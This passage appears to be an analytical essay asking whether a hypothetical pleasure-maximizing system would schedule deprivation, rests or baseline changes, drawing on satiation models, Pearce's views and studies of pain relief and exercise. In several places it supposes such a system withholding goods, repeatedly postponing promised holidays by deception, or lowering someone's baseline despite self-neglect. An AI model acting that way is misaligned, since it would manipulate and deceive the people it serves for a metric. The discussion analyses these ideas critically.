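Old misfortunes made the present look better, but recent ones made it look worse. Schwarz and Strack explain that people treat a recent event as part of their current life and compare their current life with a distant one. A newly inflicted low could therefore reduce satisfaction for years before it began to help. Most adults already have an old misfortune to recall, so a system could remind them of it instead of causing a new one.

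The best evidence about a low that people actually lived through comes from Americans who grew up during the Great Depression. According to Schwarz and Strack, those who suffered more from economic hardship as adolescents were more likely to report high well-being in old age. Years of real hardship might provide a stronger comparison than a story or a hypothetical salary. But this is a correlation among people who lived long enough to answer the survey, and it doesn't show that the later satisfaction outweighed the earlier misery.

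Fiction may work less well if people regard it as a different kind of thing. Zellner, Rohm and colleagues, in *Compared to what?*, gave people very good drinks before ordinary ones, and ran a similar experiment in which people judged birds. The ordinary items seemed less good, but the effect was much smaller when the researchers said the two sets belonged to different categories. A film about famine might therefore do little to make someone enjoy dinner more.

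If real suffering has the same limit, a maximizer using contrast to improve both meals and music might need a separate low for each. None of these studies compared a low that people experienced with one of the same kind that they only imagined, so they can't show whether the suffering itself added anything.

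## The view that rests are enough and suffering is wasted

If a story about a low can work as well as a real one, perhaps a maximizer needs no lows at all. Epicurus, in *Principal Doctrines*, held that bodily pleasure reaches its limit once the pain of want is gone, and that afterwards it "only admits of variation". On the relief view, a person who lacks nothing feels nothing, but Epicurus thought that person already has as much bodily pleasure as anyone can have. If he was right, making them hungry would reduce their pleasure, and feeding them would only restore it.

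Some economists have built models in which variation adds to total pleasure, which Epicurus did not claim. In these models, pleasures dull with repetition and recover with rest. On this view, a maximizer would space pleasures out and let circumstances improve slowly, but would never make anyone feel a want.

### Habit and satiation

A rich lunch makes dinner less enjoyable, but only for that day. Years of expensive restaurants also make each dinner less enjoyable, and they make a cheap one disappointing. The first effect is satiation, a temporary dulling that fades with time. The second is habit, which raises the baseline. Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*, combine the two:

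felt pleasure = *v*(satiation + level − baseline) − *v*(satiation)

next satiation = *s* × (satiation + level − baseline)

The curve *v* turns amounts into feelings, and *s* is the share of satiation that remains after one period. The baseline moves toward the level at speed *a*, as before. In their numerical examples, *v* is again the square root, with losses multiplied by 2.25.

The formula distinguishes a painless gap from a deprivation. With satiation alone, the baseline stays at zero, and a period without consumption gives *v*(satiation) − *v*(satiation), which is neutral. With habit alone, the same period gives *v*(−baseline), which is unpleasant. When both operate, satiation reduces the loss. Someone with a baseline of 1 who consumes nothing loses 2.25 if their satiation is 0, but only about 0.27 if it is 4. Baucells and Sarin give the example of a person who doesn't mind missing tennis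 today after playing all week.

This suggests that a rest can last until satiation falls to about the baseline. Going without sacrifices little pleasure while satiation is well above the baseline, but once satiation falls below it, the first term becomes negative and the person begins to crave what they are missing.

Baucells and Sarin expect people to form little habit for food, shelter, sleep and relationships, so that these keep giving pleasure as long as satiation is controlled. They do not test this. In the satiation-only formula, a period without food is also neutral however long the fast has lasted, so the formula can describe the gap between meals but not hunger.

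### When a gap is worth taking

To see which patterns are best, Baucells and Sarin consider a person who chooses one of two goods in each of ten periods. Good A carries twice the weight of good B, but only A causes habit or satiation.

| What A causes | Best sequence |
|---|---|
| Habit only | A A A A A A A A A A |
| Satiation only | A B A B A B A B A A |
| Both | A B A B A B A A A A |

When both operate, always choosing the good that is more pleasant at the moment means choosing A every time, for a total of 3.91. The best sequence totals 4.16. It chooses B in the second period, which gives 0.29 instead of the 0.42 A would have given, but the rest from A raises the pleasure of A in the third period from 0.39 to 0.54. A system following this sequence would sometimes refuse a person what they most wanted at that moment, but it would offer them something else they enjoyed.

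It is harder to justify a gap with nothing in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good causes no habit, that half of the satiation remains after each period, and that *v* is the square root. Once each pattern has settled, helpings of size 1 give:

| | A helping every period | A helping every other period |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure per helping | 0.414 | 0.577 |
| Pleasure per period | 0.414 | 0.289 |

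Rest makes each helping more pleasant but lowers total pleasure, because the empty periods add nothing. A system should space out its helpings if it has only ten to spread over twenty periods, but not if its supply is unlimited.

Gaps can increase total pleasure even when helpings are unlimited, if each helping is too big. Suppose that pleasure levels off more sharply, so that *v*(*x*) is 1 − e^−*x*, and that each helping has size 2. One helping every period gives about 0.12 per period, and one every other period gives 0.22. But a helping of about 0.7 every period gives 0.25, more than either.

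If satiation is the only effect at work, small, steady helpings are generally better than larger ones with gaps between them. Each helping gives pleasure now and dulls the next, and both effects depend on how full the person is just after it, so there is one best level of fullness, and steady helpings can keep the person there. Gaps are useful for things that are scarce or come in fixed sizes, such as concerts and holidays.

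*Everything in Moderation*, by Baucells and Lin Zhao (2020), presents a later version of the theory that includes a method for designing experiences around satiation. The best order is high, low, high, because the audience is fresh at the start and a strong finish has nothing after it to dull. According to Darden, the business school where Baucells works, this explains why rock concerts include quiet songs and why two three-day golfing holidays are better than one of six days. Ramspacher (2022), in *Lessons in a Pillowcase*, reports that Baucells advises parents to tell children they can have their Halloween candy later instead of telling them they can't have it.

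None of these designs includes anything unpleasant. The low point of the concert is a quieter song, which the audience may well enjoy. The strong finish also requires the experience to end, so it would matter little to a system that managed someone's whole life.

### Letting things improve slowly

Rests help less when habit is the main problem. The best plan is then the gradual rise in consumption that Baucells and Sarin found for a consumer with a low baseline and a fixed budget. They prove that this plan is still best with satiation, provided that extra consumption always adds to the total and satiation fades quickly enough relative to the speed of adaptation. In one example, a person divides 100 units between two equally good things over ten periods and can have only one of them at a time. The best plan alternates between the two while the amount rises from 3.84 to 19.30 units.

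A slow rise can give more total pleasure than a single jump, but only if the level itself adds little lasting pleasure. Suppose a person's level and baseline both start at 0, the baseline catches up after every period, and the pleasure of a gain is its square root. Raising the level to 10 at once gives about 3.2 units of pleasure and then nothing, while ten rises of 1 give 10 units. But the slow rise keeps the person below 10 for nine periods. If each unit of level gave more than about 0.15 units of lasting pleasure per period, the single jump would be better. With the gentler curve that Tversky and Kahneman estimated, the threshold is only about 0.05.

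The slow rise withholds available good things, but the person never has less than before, so they feel no loss unless they learn what the system is withholding. Baucells and Sarin point out that an uncertain time horizon would probably make the best path less steep, because someone who might die early should not have to wait for the best years.

Habit can also be a reason not to introduce a pleasure at all. Baucells and Sarin find that with three equally good and mildly habit-forming pleasures, the best plan alternates between any two and never starts the third. If the habits are much weaker, the best plan rotates all three, and if they are stronger, it includes only one. A system could therefore keep someone from ever trying opera because they would miss it later.

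### The craving that abstinence creates

The same model also offers an argument for deprivation. Baucells and Sarin write that "to experience peak utility one must have some deprivation", and mention a warm shower after a long hike in the cold. In their example, a person with no initial habit or satiation has 100 units to consume and wants the single best moment possible. Saving everything for the last period gives a peak of 10. Consuming 26 units, going without for four periods and then consuming 74 gives a peak of 12, because the first helping creates a habit and the abstinence turns it into a craving.

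They report only the peak. The table uses their settings (*a* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.5) to calculate the feeling in every period, and compares their plan with a gradual rise:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount, highest peak | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 74 | 100 |
| Felt pleasure | +5.10 | −1.33 | −5.42 | −2.47 | −1.53 | +12.00 | +6.35 |
| Amount, gradual rise | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 71 | 100 |
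| Felt pleasure | +1.73 | +0.92 | +0.82 | +0.98 | +1.21 | +6.19 | +11.85 |

The plan with the better peak has a little over half the total. The four periods of abstinence reduce the total by nearly 11 units, and ending the craving accounts for only about 3.7 of the 12 units in the final period. Part of the craving fades while the person waits, so they suffer from that part without getting any pleasure from its end.

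The first period of abstinence is fairly mild because satiation is still above the baseline. The second is the worst because satiation has fallen below it. A maximizer of total pleasure would restore the supply before the second period, while a system that maximized the pleasure of the best moment would keep waiting.

### Would a patient planner ever cycle?

Other economists have asked whether someone who plans ahead would choose to alternate between indulgence and abstinence. In Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's 1988 theory of rational addiction, past consumption builds up a stock that fades over time and affects how much a person gains from consuming more. *Cyclical Consumption Patterns and Rational Addiction* (Dockner and Feichtinger, 1991) proves that if each good builds up only one stock, the best consumption path moves in one direction and never cycles.

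A cycle requires one good to build up two stocks with opposite effects. In Dockner and Feichtinger's example, eating builds up an appetite, which fades quickly and leads the person to eat more, and adds weight, which fades slowly and leads them to eat less. When both are low, the person eats more and more. Appetite grows faster at first, but weight is still rising when eating levels off, and eventually the person diets. Appetite and weight then fall until the cycle starts again.

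In the numerical example, a lasting cycle appears only at discount rates just above 5.82 per unit of time. At that rate, a pleasure one unit of time away counts for about 0.3 percent of its present size, which is extreme impatience. The weight would take about five units of time to fall by half if left alone, and by then its effects would count for practically nothing in the person's plans.

The averaging argument explains why a patient maximizer would not follow these cycles. Utility in this example is jointly concave in consumption and both stocks, so without discounting, a steady diet at the cycle's average is at least as good as the cycle. This doesn't rule out a few swings on the way to a steady diet. The utility function also has no neutral point, so we cannot tell from the model whether the dieting phase would be a painless rest or a period of hunger.

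### Is a gap itself a deprivation?

A person waiting for a pleasure usually wants it, and if wanting hurts, a gap is only a milder form of deprivation. In the first numerical example above, rest raised the pleasure of a helping from 0.414 to 0.577, a gain of 0.163. Wanting that caused more than 0.163 of suffering in each gap would cancel the benefit, compared with having the helpings one after another and then forgetting about them.

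H. R. Marshall thought that desire was always painful. His contemporary, the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, disagreed in *Methods of Ethics*. Sidgwick found ordinary hunger painful only when he was ill or when a meal was abnormally late. He also thought that desire was often part of a very pleasant state, as long as nothing thwarted efforts to satisfy it. His best example is a game. Players seldom care about winning before they start, but the contest creates a wish to win without first making them miserable, and this wish makes both the playing and the victory more enjoyable.

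Both men relied largely on introspection, and people may differ. In *The feeling-tone of desire and aversion* (1892), Sidgwick allowed that desire is more painful for some people than for others, and suggested that his opponents had mainly considered cases where desire is very prominent. Kavanagh, Andrade and May (2005), in *Imaginary relish and exquisite torture*, argue that one desire can be both pleasant and painful, because imagining the desired thing is briefly rewarding but also makes the person more aware of lacking it.

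The psychologist G. F. Stout, whom Sidgwick quotes in *Methods of Ethics*, poses a harder challenge. Stout thought that thwarted effort was painful, but that a struggle, if not too long or intense, could increase the pleasure of success by far more than the pain it caused. If so, some suffering would not be wasted. But Stout was describing people who work toward a goal, and part of their pleasure may come from their own achievement, which is missing when a machine withholds someone's dinner and then provides it.

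Waiting can also be pleasant in itself. Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* lists the pleasures of expectation separately from the pleasures of relief. In *Temporal Profiles of Instant Utility During Anticipation, Event, and Recall*, Baucells and Bellezza (2016) model a person who enjoys imagining a coming event but gets used to the idea while waiting, which makes the event itself less enjoyable. The best wait is therefore limited, and for some events a complete surprise is better. In one of their numerical examples, a wait of 55 units of time gives the most pleasure from anticipation, but a wait of 7 gives the most total pleasure.

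They also surveyed 373 people who had signed up for an obstacle race. Among those in the first third of their wait, 88 percent rated their excitement at least 6 out of 7, compared with 70 percent in the middle third and 81 percent in the last. The long wait does not seem to have felt like a deprivation, though the three groups were made up of different people and all had chosen to enter. In another survey, people wanted about a week's notice of a dinner at a fancy restaurant and six months' notice of their best friend's wedding.

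How a maximizer should handle a gap therefore depends on how the person feels during it. If they look forward to the next helping, the maximizer should tell them when it is coming and keep the wait fairly short. If they suffer, the satiation model favors smaller helpings or another pleasure in between. If they are already used to having something, the habit model favors not interrupting the supply.

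Anticipation also gives the system a reason to deceive. Baucells and Bellezza show that whenever some anticipation is worthwhile, postponing the event at the last moment is too, because the person has already enjoyed looking forward to it and can do so again. The gain shrinks as the wait gets longer, and it depends on the person not expecting the delay. Their formula leaves out any disappointment at the postponement, although they cite evidence that people are disappointed when a pleasant event is canceled. A system that ignored this disappointment could keep promising the same holiday and putting it off, counting each delay as a gain.

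## The view that a maximizer would change the baseline itself

The schedules considered so far arrange a person's circumstances around a fixed process of adaptation. A system that could alter adaptation would not need them. The person in the running example feels neutral at the ceiling because their baseline has risen to 10. If the system lowered the baseline to 5 and held it there, they would feel +5 in every period without losing anything.

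In that example, lows produce much less pleasure than a lowered baseline. If the person feels gains and losses equally, lows total zero at best. If gains count double, the dip from 10 to 6 yields a total of +4 by the time the person has fully recovered, and the cycle between 0 and 10 yields about 3.3 per period. But doubling gains would also double the pleasure from the lowered baseline, to 10 per period.

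The formula gives no reason to stop at 5. With a baseline of −100, the person would feel +110 at the ceiling and +100 with nothing at all, so their circumstances would hardly matter. A real brain presumably has a limit to how much pleasure it can produce, but the model doesn't include one.

### Pearce's proposal

The British philosopher David Pearce has long argued for changing the baseline. *The Hedonistic Imperative*, published on HedWeb, proposes using genetic engineering and nanotechnology to replace pain with a motivational system "based on heritable gradients of bliss". Pearce thinks better circumstances cannot change the baseline because people adapt to them. In *The End of Suffering*, published in Philosophy Now, he writes, "No amount of purely environmental improvement can cheat the hedonistic treadmill".

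Pearce wants to raise the set point and leave adaptation in place. In the running example, the system would add 5 to whatever the person feels and let the baseline keep moving. Adaptation would then help the person recover from a loss. If the level fell from 10 to 4 and stayed there, a person whose baseline was held at 5 would feel −1 in every period from then on. With a raised set point, the person would feel −1, then +2, then +3.5, and so on back toward +5.

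In HedWeb's *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), Pearce also considers "wireheading", direct electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centers. He reports that it is as rewarding after two days as after two minutes. But he argues that uniform bliss would make people insensitive to their surroundings and uninterested in raising children, so he wants pleasure that still varies with events. Astral Codex Ten's *Profile* illustrates his idea with a scale of human feeling that now runs from −50 to +50 and in Pearce's future would run from +50 to +150. People could still prefer Mozart to Beethoven.

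A maximizer of total pleasure would not value this variation for its own sake, since a constant +150 would give a higher total. It would keep the variation only if people needed it to look after themselves. Pearce allows that people might one day enjoy uniform bliss while machines handled everything unpleasant. The system in the running example already manages the person's circumstances.

A case in Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* suggests that brain stimulation can change feelings without changing a person's circumstances. Doctors had implanted electrodes in the reward system of a 33-year-old German man to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. As a neurologist raised the voltage from 1 to 4 volts, the man's rating of his happiness rose from about 2 out of 10 to 10, and his anxiety disappeared. At 5 volts the feeling was "a bit too much", and the anxiety returned. He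 had been ill for years, so some of the pleasure may have been relief. The ratings come from one session, so they don't show whether the pleasure would have lasted.

### Can there be pleasure without pain?

In *If It Were Possible to Abolish Suffering, Should We Do It?*, Pearce and Bastian (2020) debated the most common objection to this proposal. Bastian, a psychologist, argues that experience is relative. If very high set points were normal, he asks, how would anyone know they were high? He also thinks a life full of pleasure becomes less pleasurable without something worse to compare it with.

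Bastian's question about knowledge isn't a problem for the maximizer, because a mood is no less good when the person doesn't know it is unusually good. His claim that the pleasure would fade is more serious, and Parducci's range-frequency theory seems to support it. Under that theory, adding 100 to the level of every experience wouldn't change the average judgment, because each experience would keep its rank and its position in the range.

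Pearce replies that mood is unlike income. A 25 percent raise may disappoint someone whose colleagues got 50 percent, but he thinks an improvement in the brain's reward circuitry would not disappoint them. In Parducci's terms, a raise changes the levels a person compares, whereas Pearce wants to add to the resulting feeling. This answers the objection only if the brain does not also adapt to the intervention, and Bastian expects it would.

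Even if pleasure needs contrast, it may not need pain. Bastian says the contrast can be with something "less pleasant", though he thinks something unpleasant works better. Pearce's scale from +50 to +150 has as much room for contrast as the present scale.

Pearce also points out that lifelong depressives suffer terribly without any happiness to compare their misery with, so perhaps happiness doesn't need a contrast either. But pleasure and pain may work differently, and few depressed people can have gone through life without a single pleasant moment.

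People with lasting high mood, whom psychiatrists call hyperthymic, offer a more direct test. *Typology of hyperthymic personalities with affective phases* (Barkhatova, Churkina and Sorokin, 2024) describes them as optimistic, energetic and self-confident, and notes that they rarely seek help, so there are few figures on how common they are. All 50 hyperthymic people in that study had had episodes of mood disorder, but they were patients at a psychiatric clinic and so were hardly typical. *The association between affective temperaments and depressive symptoms* found only a weak link between a hyperthymic temperament and fewer symptoms of depression among Polish medical students. Cheerfulness can evidently be a lasting trait, but these studies don't show that it can exist without lows.

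### The woman who felt almost no pain

The most striking case is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman whom *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes without naming. At 66 she had a hand operation that is normally very painful, and afterwards she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol. She had often burned herself and noticed only when she smelled her flesh burning. Very hot chili peppers gave her a brief "pleasant glow". She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and the researchers described her as happy and optimistic. She also reported frequent memory lapses.

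Habib and colleagues traced her condition to two genetic differences. One was a common variant of the gene *FAAH*, which makes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a cannabis-like substance the body produces. The other was a missing stretch of DNA in a neighboring gene, *FAAH-OUT*. Her blood contained about 70 percent more anandamide than the blood of four other people. Her son had only the second difference and was partly insensitive to pain.

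One such person is enough to refute the claim that happiness requires regular pain, but her case doesn't refute the weaker claim that it requires some suffering, because she has had some. Morphine once left her with severe nausea and vomiting for two days. According to Astral Codex Ten, she also cries at sad films, and she has seen plenty of other people in pain. The case also doesn't show how much pleasure she feels, since a score of zero for depression means an absence of symptoms rather than great happiness.

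It is also unclear whether the same genetic change would make anyone else happy. Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, removed the same stretch of DNA from human kidney cells and found that *FAAH* activity fell by about half. This supports the proposed mechanism but is not evidence about mood. Astral Codex Ten reports that an amateur analyst found a few people in a large British database with the same pair of mutations and no unusual resistance to pain. *FAAH rs324420 Polymorphism in People With Opioid and Methamphetamine Use Disorders* found no significant difference in anxiety or depression between people with and without the common variant.

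### What adaptation does for learning

A system that removed adaptation might also remove something useful. Dubey and colleagues tested this idea with simulated agents that received a reward at each step:

reward = *w*₁ × *r* + *w*₂ × (*r* − expectation) + *w*₃ × (*r* − aspiration)

Here *r* is what the agent obtains from the world, such as food. The expectation is the agent's current estimate of the value of the action it took. This estimate rises as the action keeps succeeding, so the middle term works like adaptation. The aspiration is a benchmark that the researchers set. The weights *w* run from 0 to 1, and a standard agent's reward has only the first term. Dubey and colleagues treated the whole reward as the agent's happiness at that moment, but acknowledged that this was a simplification.

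The agents had to find food in a grid of 7 by 7 squares with walls, poison and traps. Each step on the food square gave +1, each step on poison gave −1, and all other squares gave 0. In one version, an agent that found the food could stay there for the rest of its 2,500 steps. In another, each meal sent the agent to a random square, and it had 12,500 steps. In a third, the agent could stay but the food moved every 1,250 steps, and it had 5,000 steps. The table gives the average total of *r* for agents with only one of the three terms:

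| | Standard | Expectation | Aspiration | Happiness of the aspiration agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | −153 |
| Agent moves after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | +147 |
| Food moves | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | −1,831 |

The last column is an illustration based on their figures. It subtracts the aspiration from *r* at every step and ignores the weights, which would change the size of each total but not its sign.

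Aspiration helps by making empty squares unpleasant. With an aspiration of 0.95, an empty square gives −0.95, so the agent moves on to squares it has not tried. To a standard agent all empty squares are neutral, so it wanders among them. Expectation makes little difference when the food stays put, but it helps when the food moves, because an agent that has come to expect food finds its absence unpleasant sooner. Agents with both aspiration and expectation did best when the food moved, averaging 2,846. Removing adaptation would therefore do the most harm in a changing world.

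But a maximizer of pleasure would not choose the agents that found the most food. The standard agent's happiness is its total of *r*, which is higher than the aspiration agent's happiness in all three versions. Better learning would matter to the maximizer only if it led to enough extra pleasure later.

Dissatisfaction may not be necessary for learning. In a simpler task, agents chose repeatedly among ten options with different average payoffs. Agents with a fixed aspiration earned 4,649 on average and standard agents earned 4,384, but a well-known algorithm that favors less-tried options earned 4,876. The algorithm did worse than the aspiration agents after the payoffs suddenly changed, though it was not designed for changing conditions.

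Learning matters most when people have to find or protect good things for themselves. Dubey and colleagues note that an agent with an aspiration of −0.1 would be pleased with every empty square and would probably never find the food. Nautilus describes a woman who spent whole days stimulating herself with an electrode meant for chronic pain and neglected her family and hygiene. Pain also teaches people to avoid injury. The Conversation's *The painless woman helps us see how anxiety and fear fit* notes that people born unable to feel pain often injure themselves, and Bastian doubts that a drop in pleasure could replace pain as a warning.

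The maximizer might lower someone's baseline even if this led to serious self-neglect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone with a baseline of 5 looks after themselves, stays at a level of 10 and feels +5 in each of 100 periods, for a total of 500. With a baseline of −5, they become so contented that they neglect themselves and their level slips to 2, but they feel +7 in each period, for a total of 700. The maximizer would prefer the lower baseline unless the neglect shortened their life to 71 periods or fewer.

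If the system provides everything the person needs, they lose little by learning less. It could also wait to raise their set point until they have learned what they need to know. Dubey and colleagues suggest something similar for agents that have reached a desired level of performance. On a larger grid, where each meal sent the agent back to the start, a constant aspiration made the starting squares so unpleasant that the agent began to avoid the food. Lowering the aspiration by 10 percent halfway through raised its average total from 132 to 145.

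### When lows become the best option again

If the system cannot change the brain, it can only change the person's circumstances. This is largely the case today. Mikaeili and colleagues note that none of the many drugs developed to block the FAAH enzyme has reached the clinic. Astral Codex Ten points out that a genetic change like Cameron's would have to be made in an embryo, which is illegal and would not help anyone already alive. Brain stimulation requires surgery, which costs $50,000 to $100,000, plus $20,000 for the device, according to Nautilus.

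The law may also forbid changing the baseline, or a doctor or the person may refuse. The German patient returned the next day and asked for a higher voltage so that he could be "a little happier". The neurologist said no, partly so that good events could still feel good. Such limits are a reason to schedule deprivation only if they restrict it less than they restrict changes to the brain. If the person refuses both, the system can still use rests and gradual improvements.

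The change may also wear off. Pearce rejects recreational drugs because the brain corrects for them, and a neurologist in the Nautilus article warns that people whose reward system is stimulated will demand "more and more current". Suppose the maximizer can lower the baseline in the running example to 5 but cannot stop it from rising again. The person feels +5, then +2.5, then +1.25, for a total approaching 10. If the maximizer can repeat the change every period, they feel +5 each time and the drift doesn't matter. If it can do so only once every ten periods, their pleasure averages about 1 per period.

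That is still better than scheduling lows if the person feels gains and losses equally. If gains count double, the average rises to about 2, but alternating the level between 0 and 10 gives an average of about 3.3, so the system would have a reason to take things away again.

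## Does relief outweigh the suffering that buys it?

If the system cannot permanently change the baseline, its decision to schedule lows depends on whether the pleasure that follows a pain is greater than the pain. To find out, researchers would need people to rate how they felt from the start of the pain until the relief had faded, on a single scale with a true zero. They would also need to know how the same people would have felt without the pain, since someone who feels good after a cold bath may have felt just as good before it.

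Hardly any experiment does all of this. Psychologists have mostly wanted to know whether relief is pleasant at all, which requires measuring only the relief. In *The Positive Consequences of Pain*, Bastian and colleagues collect many benefits of pain but say they do not try to weigh them against its harms.

### Pain in place of a worse pain

The experiment in *The importance of context* comes closer than most, because it measured both the pain and the relief on scales with a marked neutral point. Sixteen volunteers lay in a brain scanner for two sessions while a device heated their forearms for four seconds at a time. In the relief session, a red screen warned of intense pain. Half the time the intense pain came, and half the time an arrow announced a moderate pain instead. In the comparison session, a green screen announced harmless warmth, but half the time the same moderate pain came.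 Participants rated how they felt about the outcome and how painful or pleasant the sensation was, from −5 to +5. The sums below add one moderate pain to one of the other stimulus in that session:

| | Moderate pain | Other stimulus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome, relief session | +2.3 | −2.6 (intense pain) | −0.3 |
| Outcome, comparison session | −0.8 | +2.6 (warmth) | +1.8 |
| Sensation, relief session | +1.1 | −4.0 (intense pain) | −2.9 |
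| Sensation, comparison session | −1.2 | +2.6 (warmth) | +1.4 |

The threat of something worse made the moderate pain pleasant, but participants also had to endure the intense pain on other trials. The relief session was therefore worse than the comparison session by 2.1 points per pair on one scale and 4.3 on the other. These sums leave out the six seconds of waiting before each stimulus. Participants rated their dread during the wait at 5.7 in the relief session and 2.7 in the comparison session. These ratings can't be subtracted from the sums because they use a separate scale, from no dread to intense dread, but counting the dread would make the relief session look even worse.

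The relief session might have a higher total if intense pain were rarer. If the ratings stayed the same, its total would exceed the comparison session's on the outcome scale whenever intense pain made up less than about 29 percent of its trials, and on the sensation scale whenever it made up less than about 8 percent. This resembles Parducci's case for a rare extreme low, but the researchers did not vary how often the intense pain came.

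Even then, the policy would help only someone who had to suffer the moderate pains anyway. Participants still rated moderate pain in the relief session below warmth, so a system free to choose would provide warmth every time. The researchers also predict that the effect would shrink or disappear if intense pain, moderate pain and warmth all came in the same session. A person whose life included ordinary comforts might then get little pleasure from escaping a worse pain.

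### Two minutes in cold water

Longer pains seem to give better value. Henri, Marchand and colleagues (2022), in *Inter-subject variability of pleasant pain relief using a data-driven approach*, had 122 volunteers put one arm in water at 10°C, up to the shoulder, for as long as two minutes. The volunteers rated the unpleasantness from 0 to 100 every 30 seconds, and then rated the pleasure of relief in the same way for four minutes. The averages were 43.6 and 41.2. Multiplying each by its duration in minutes gives:

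unpleasantness = 2 × 43.6 = 87

pleasure = 4 × 41.2 = 165

Bitar, Marchand and Potvin (2018), in *Pleasant Pain Relief and Inhibitory Conditioned Pain Modulation*, had used the same method with 27 people. Their figures give 96 for unpleasantness and 160 for pleasure, and the pleasure rating was still 26.3 when they stopped collecting ratings. Taken at face value, these results put *k*, the ratio of the after-effect to the pain, well above 1 without the repetition that Solomon's theory requires.

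But the two ratings used different scales. The unpleasantness scale went up to the most unpleasant experience imaginable, while the pleasure scale went from "I feel relief, but no pleasure" to the most intense pleasure possible. We therefore can't assume that a point on one scale equals a point on the other. If a point of unpleasantness counts for twice as much as a point of pleasure, the total from Henri and colleagues' figures falls from about +78 to about −10. The pleasure scale also didn't measure displeasure, so someone whose arm still ached could report nothing worse than 0.

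The instructions may have raised the pleasure ratings too. Both teams asked participants to imagine coming home after 20 minutes in a snowstorm at −30°C, and told them that the warmth would bring relief and pleasure. Bitar and colleagues list this as a limitation because it may have influenced what participants expected. Neither team asked anyone to rate the pleasure of taking an arm out of lukewarm water, a comparison that would have shown how much of the reported pleasure came from the pain.

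Henri and colleagues sorted their volunteers into four groups according to how unpleasant they found the water. The least bothered group averaged 11.5 for unpleasantness and 22.8 for relief, and the most bothered group averaged 67.7 and 56.7. The most bothered group thus reported nearly six times the unpleasantness but only about two and a half times the pleasure from relief. Mild pains may bring the most pleasure relative to the suffering, or people may report some pleasure whenever researchers tell them to expect it, but neither explanation is a reason to choose severe pain.

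*Feeling Worse to Feel Better* (Franklin and colleagues) measured two reflexes instead of using rating scales. The blink that follows a sudden noise weakens when a person feels less bad, and the twitch of a small muscle behind the ear strengthens when a person feels good. When pain stopped, the blink weakened and the twitch strengthened for at least several seconds. *A psychophysiological investigation into the emotional effects of pain offset* (Lee and Franklin, 2012) describes similar results from 40 participants. Relief therefore seems to be a pleasure as well as the end of a displeasure. But reflexes can't be added up as amounts of pleasure, and a few seconds of relief would be worth much less than four minutes.

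Pain may also make the experience that follows it more enjoyable. *Gaining the Upper Hand?*, published in 2026, describes an experiment by Bastian and colleagues in which people held a hand in water for 90 seconds and then ate a chocolate biscuit. Those who had used ice water enjoyed the biscuit more than those who had used water at room temperature. The extra enjoyment would justify the ice water only if it outweighed the pain, and this comparison measured only the enjoyment.

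### Hard exercise

Exercise provides a fuller record, because researchers often ask people how they feel before, during and after a session. Jung, Bourne and Little (2014), in *Where Does HIT Fit?*, had 44 adults who did little exercise ride a stationary bicycle on three days, a week apart. One session was 40 minutes at a moderate pace and another was 20 minutes at a hard pace. The third was 20 minutes of intervals, in which one-minute sprints alternated with a minute of easy pedaling. Participants rated their feelings from −5, very bad, to +5, very good:

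| | Moderate | Intervals | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3.15 | 3.02 | 3.04 |
| Near the end | 2.10 | −0.20 | −1.27 |
| Just after | 2.85 | 1.42 | 0.84 |
| 20 minutes after | 3.61 | 3.29 | 2.79 |
| Total loss, in point-minutes | 19 | 54 | 82 |

The last row is an illustration based on their nine ratings per session. It joins the ratings with straight lines, ignores the warm-up and cool-down, and compares the result with staying at the starting rating. A loss of one point for one minute counts as 1.

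Twenty minutes after the intervals, participants felt 0.27 points better than before they started. That gain would have to last about 200 minutes to make up for the loss. After moderate exercise, the gain was 0.46 and the loss was much smaller, so the gain would have to last only about 40 minutes. After hard exercise, participants still felt worse than at the start. In *Different Endurance Exercise Modalities, Different Affective Response*, participants also ended up feeling better than at the start after intervals and worse after continuous hard exercise.

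More discomfort therefore did not lead to more pleasure afterwards, at least within 20 minutes. A mild good mood that lasted all afternoon could still reverse the result, and Solomon's parachutists reported highs that lasted several hours. Jung and colleagues also did not include a session of sitting still, which might itself have changed how people felt. Exercise can also improve health, so a maximizer might accept the discomfort for that reason, even if the feeling afterwards never made up for it.

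### Exams, low moods and skydiving

Craig and Siegel (1979) tested Solomon's theory directly on mood in *Does negative affect beget positive affect?*, giving students a mood checklist just before and immediately after a final exam. Unpleasant feelings fell and euphoria rose, as the theory predicts. But the minutes before a final exam are probably among the worst of a student's week, so even an ordinary mood afterwards would have looked like an improvement. To judge whether the relief outweighed the suffering, we would also need to know how the students felt during the exam, in the worried days before it and on a normal day.

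*Induction of depressed mood* (1984) came closer to the design that the question needs. It compared a group put through a standard procedure for lowering mood with two control groups. Everyone reported their mood before, during and several times after the procedure. The results did not fully meet the study's criteria for an opponent process and suggested that the theory may not apply to depressed mood induced this way. This counts against any plan to make someone miserable for the sake of a rebound, although a single session can't show whether a rebound would grow with repetition.

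If Solomon was right about repetition, experienced skydivers should be less anxious before a jump and happier after it than first-time jumpers. Meyer, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Experience, cortisol reactivity, and the coordination of emotional responses to skydiving*, compared 29 first-time jumpers with 15 experienced ones, half of whom had made at least 208 jumps, and found no significant difference in either. Across both groups, happiness rose by 41 percent from before the jump to just after landing, and anxiety fell by half.

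The groups were small, and the beginners jumped strapped to an instructor while the experienced jumpers jumped alone. Meyer and colleagues also cite a study of 105 skydivers in which the more experienced ones were less anxious. In their own study, cortisol rose less and recovered faster in the experienced jumpers, even though the two groups reported much the same feelings. So the changes in heart rate that Solomon saw in his dogs may not have come with a change in feeling. Meyer and colleagues measured anxiety and happiness on separate scales, so we cannot subtract the fear from the joy.

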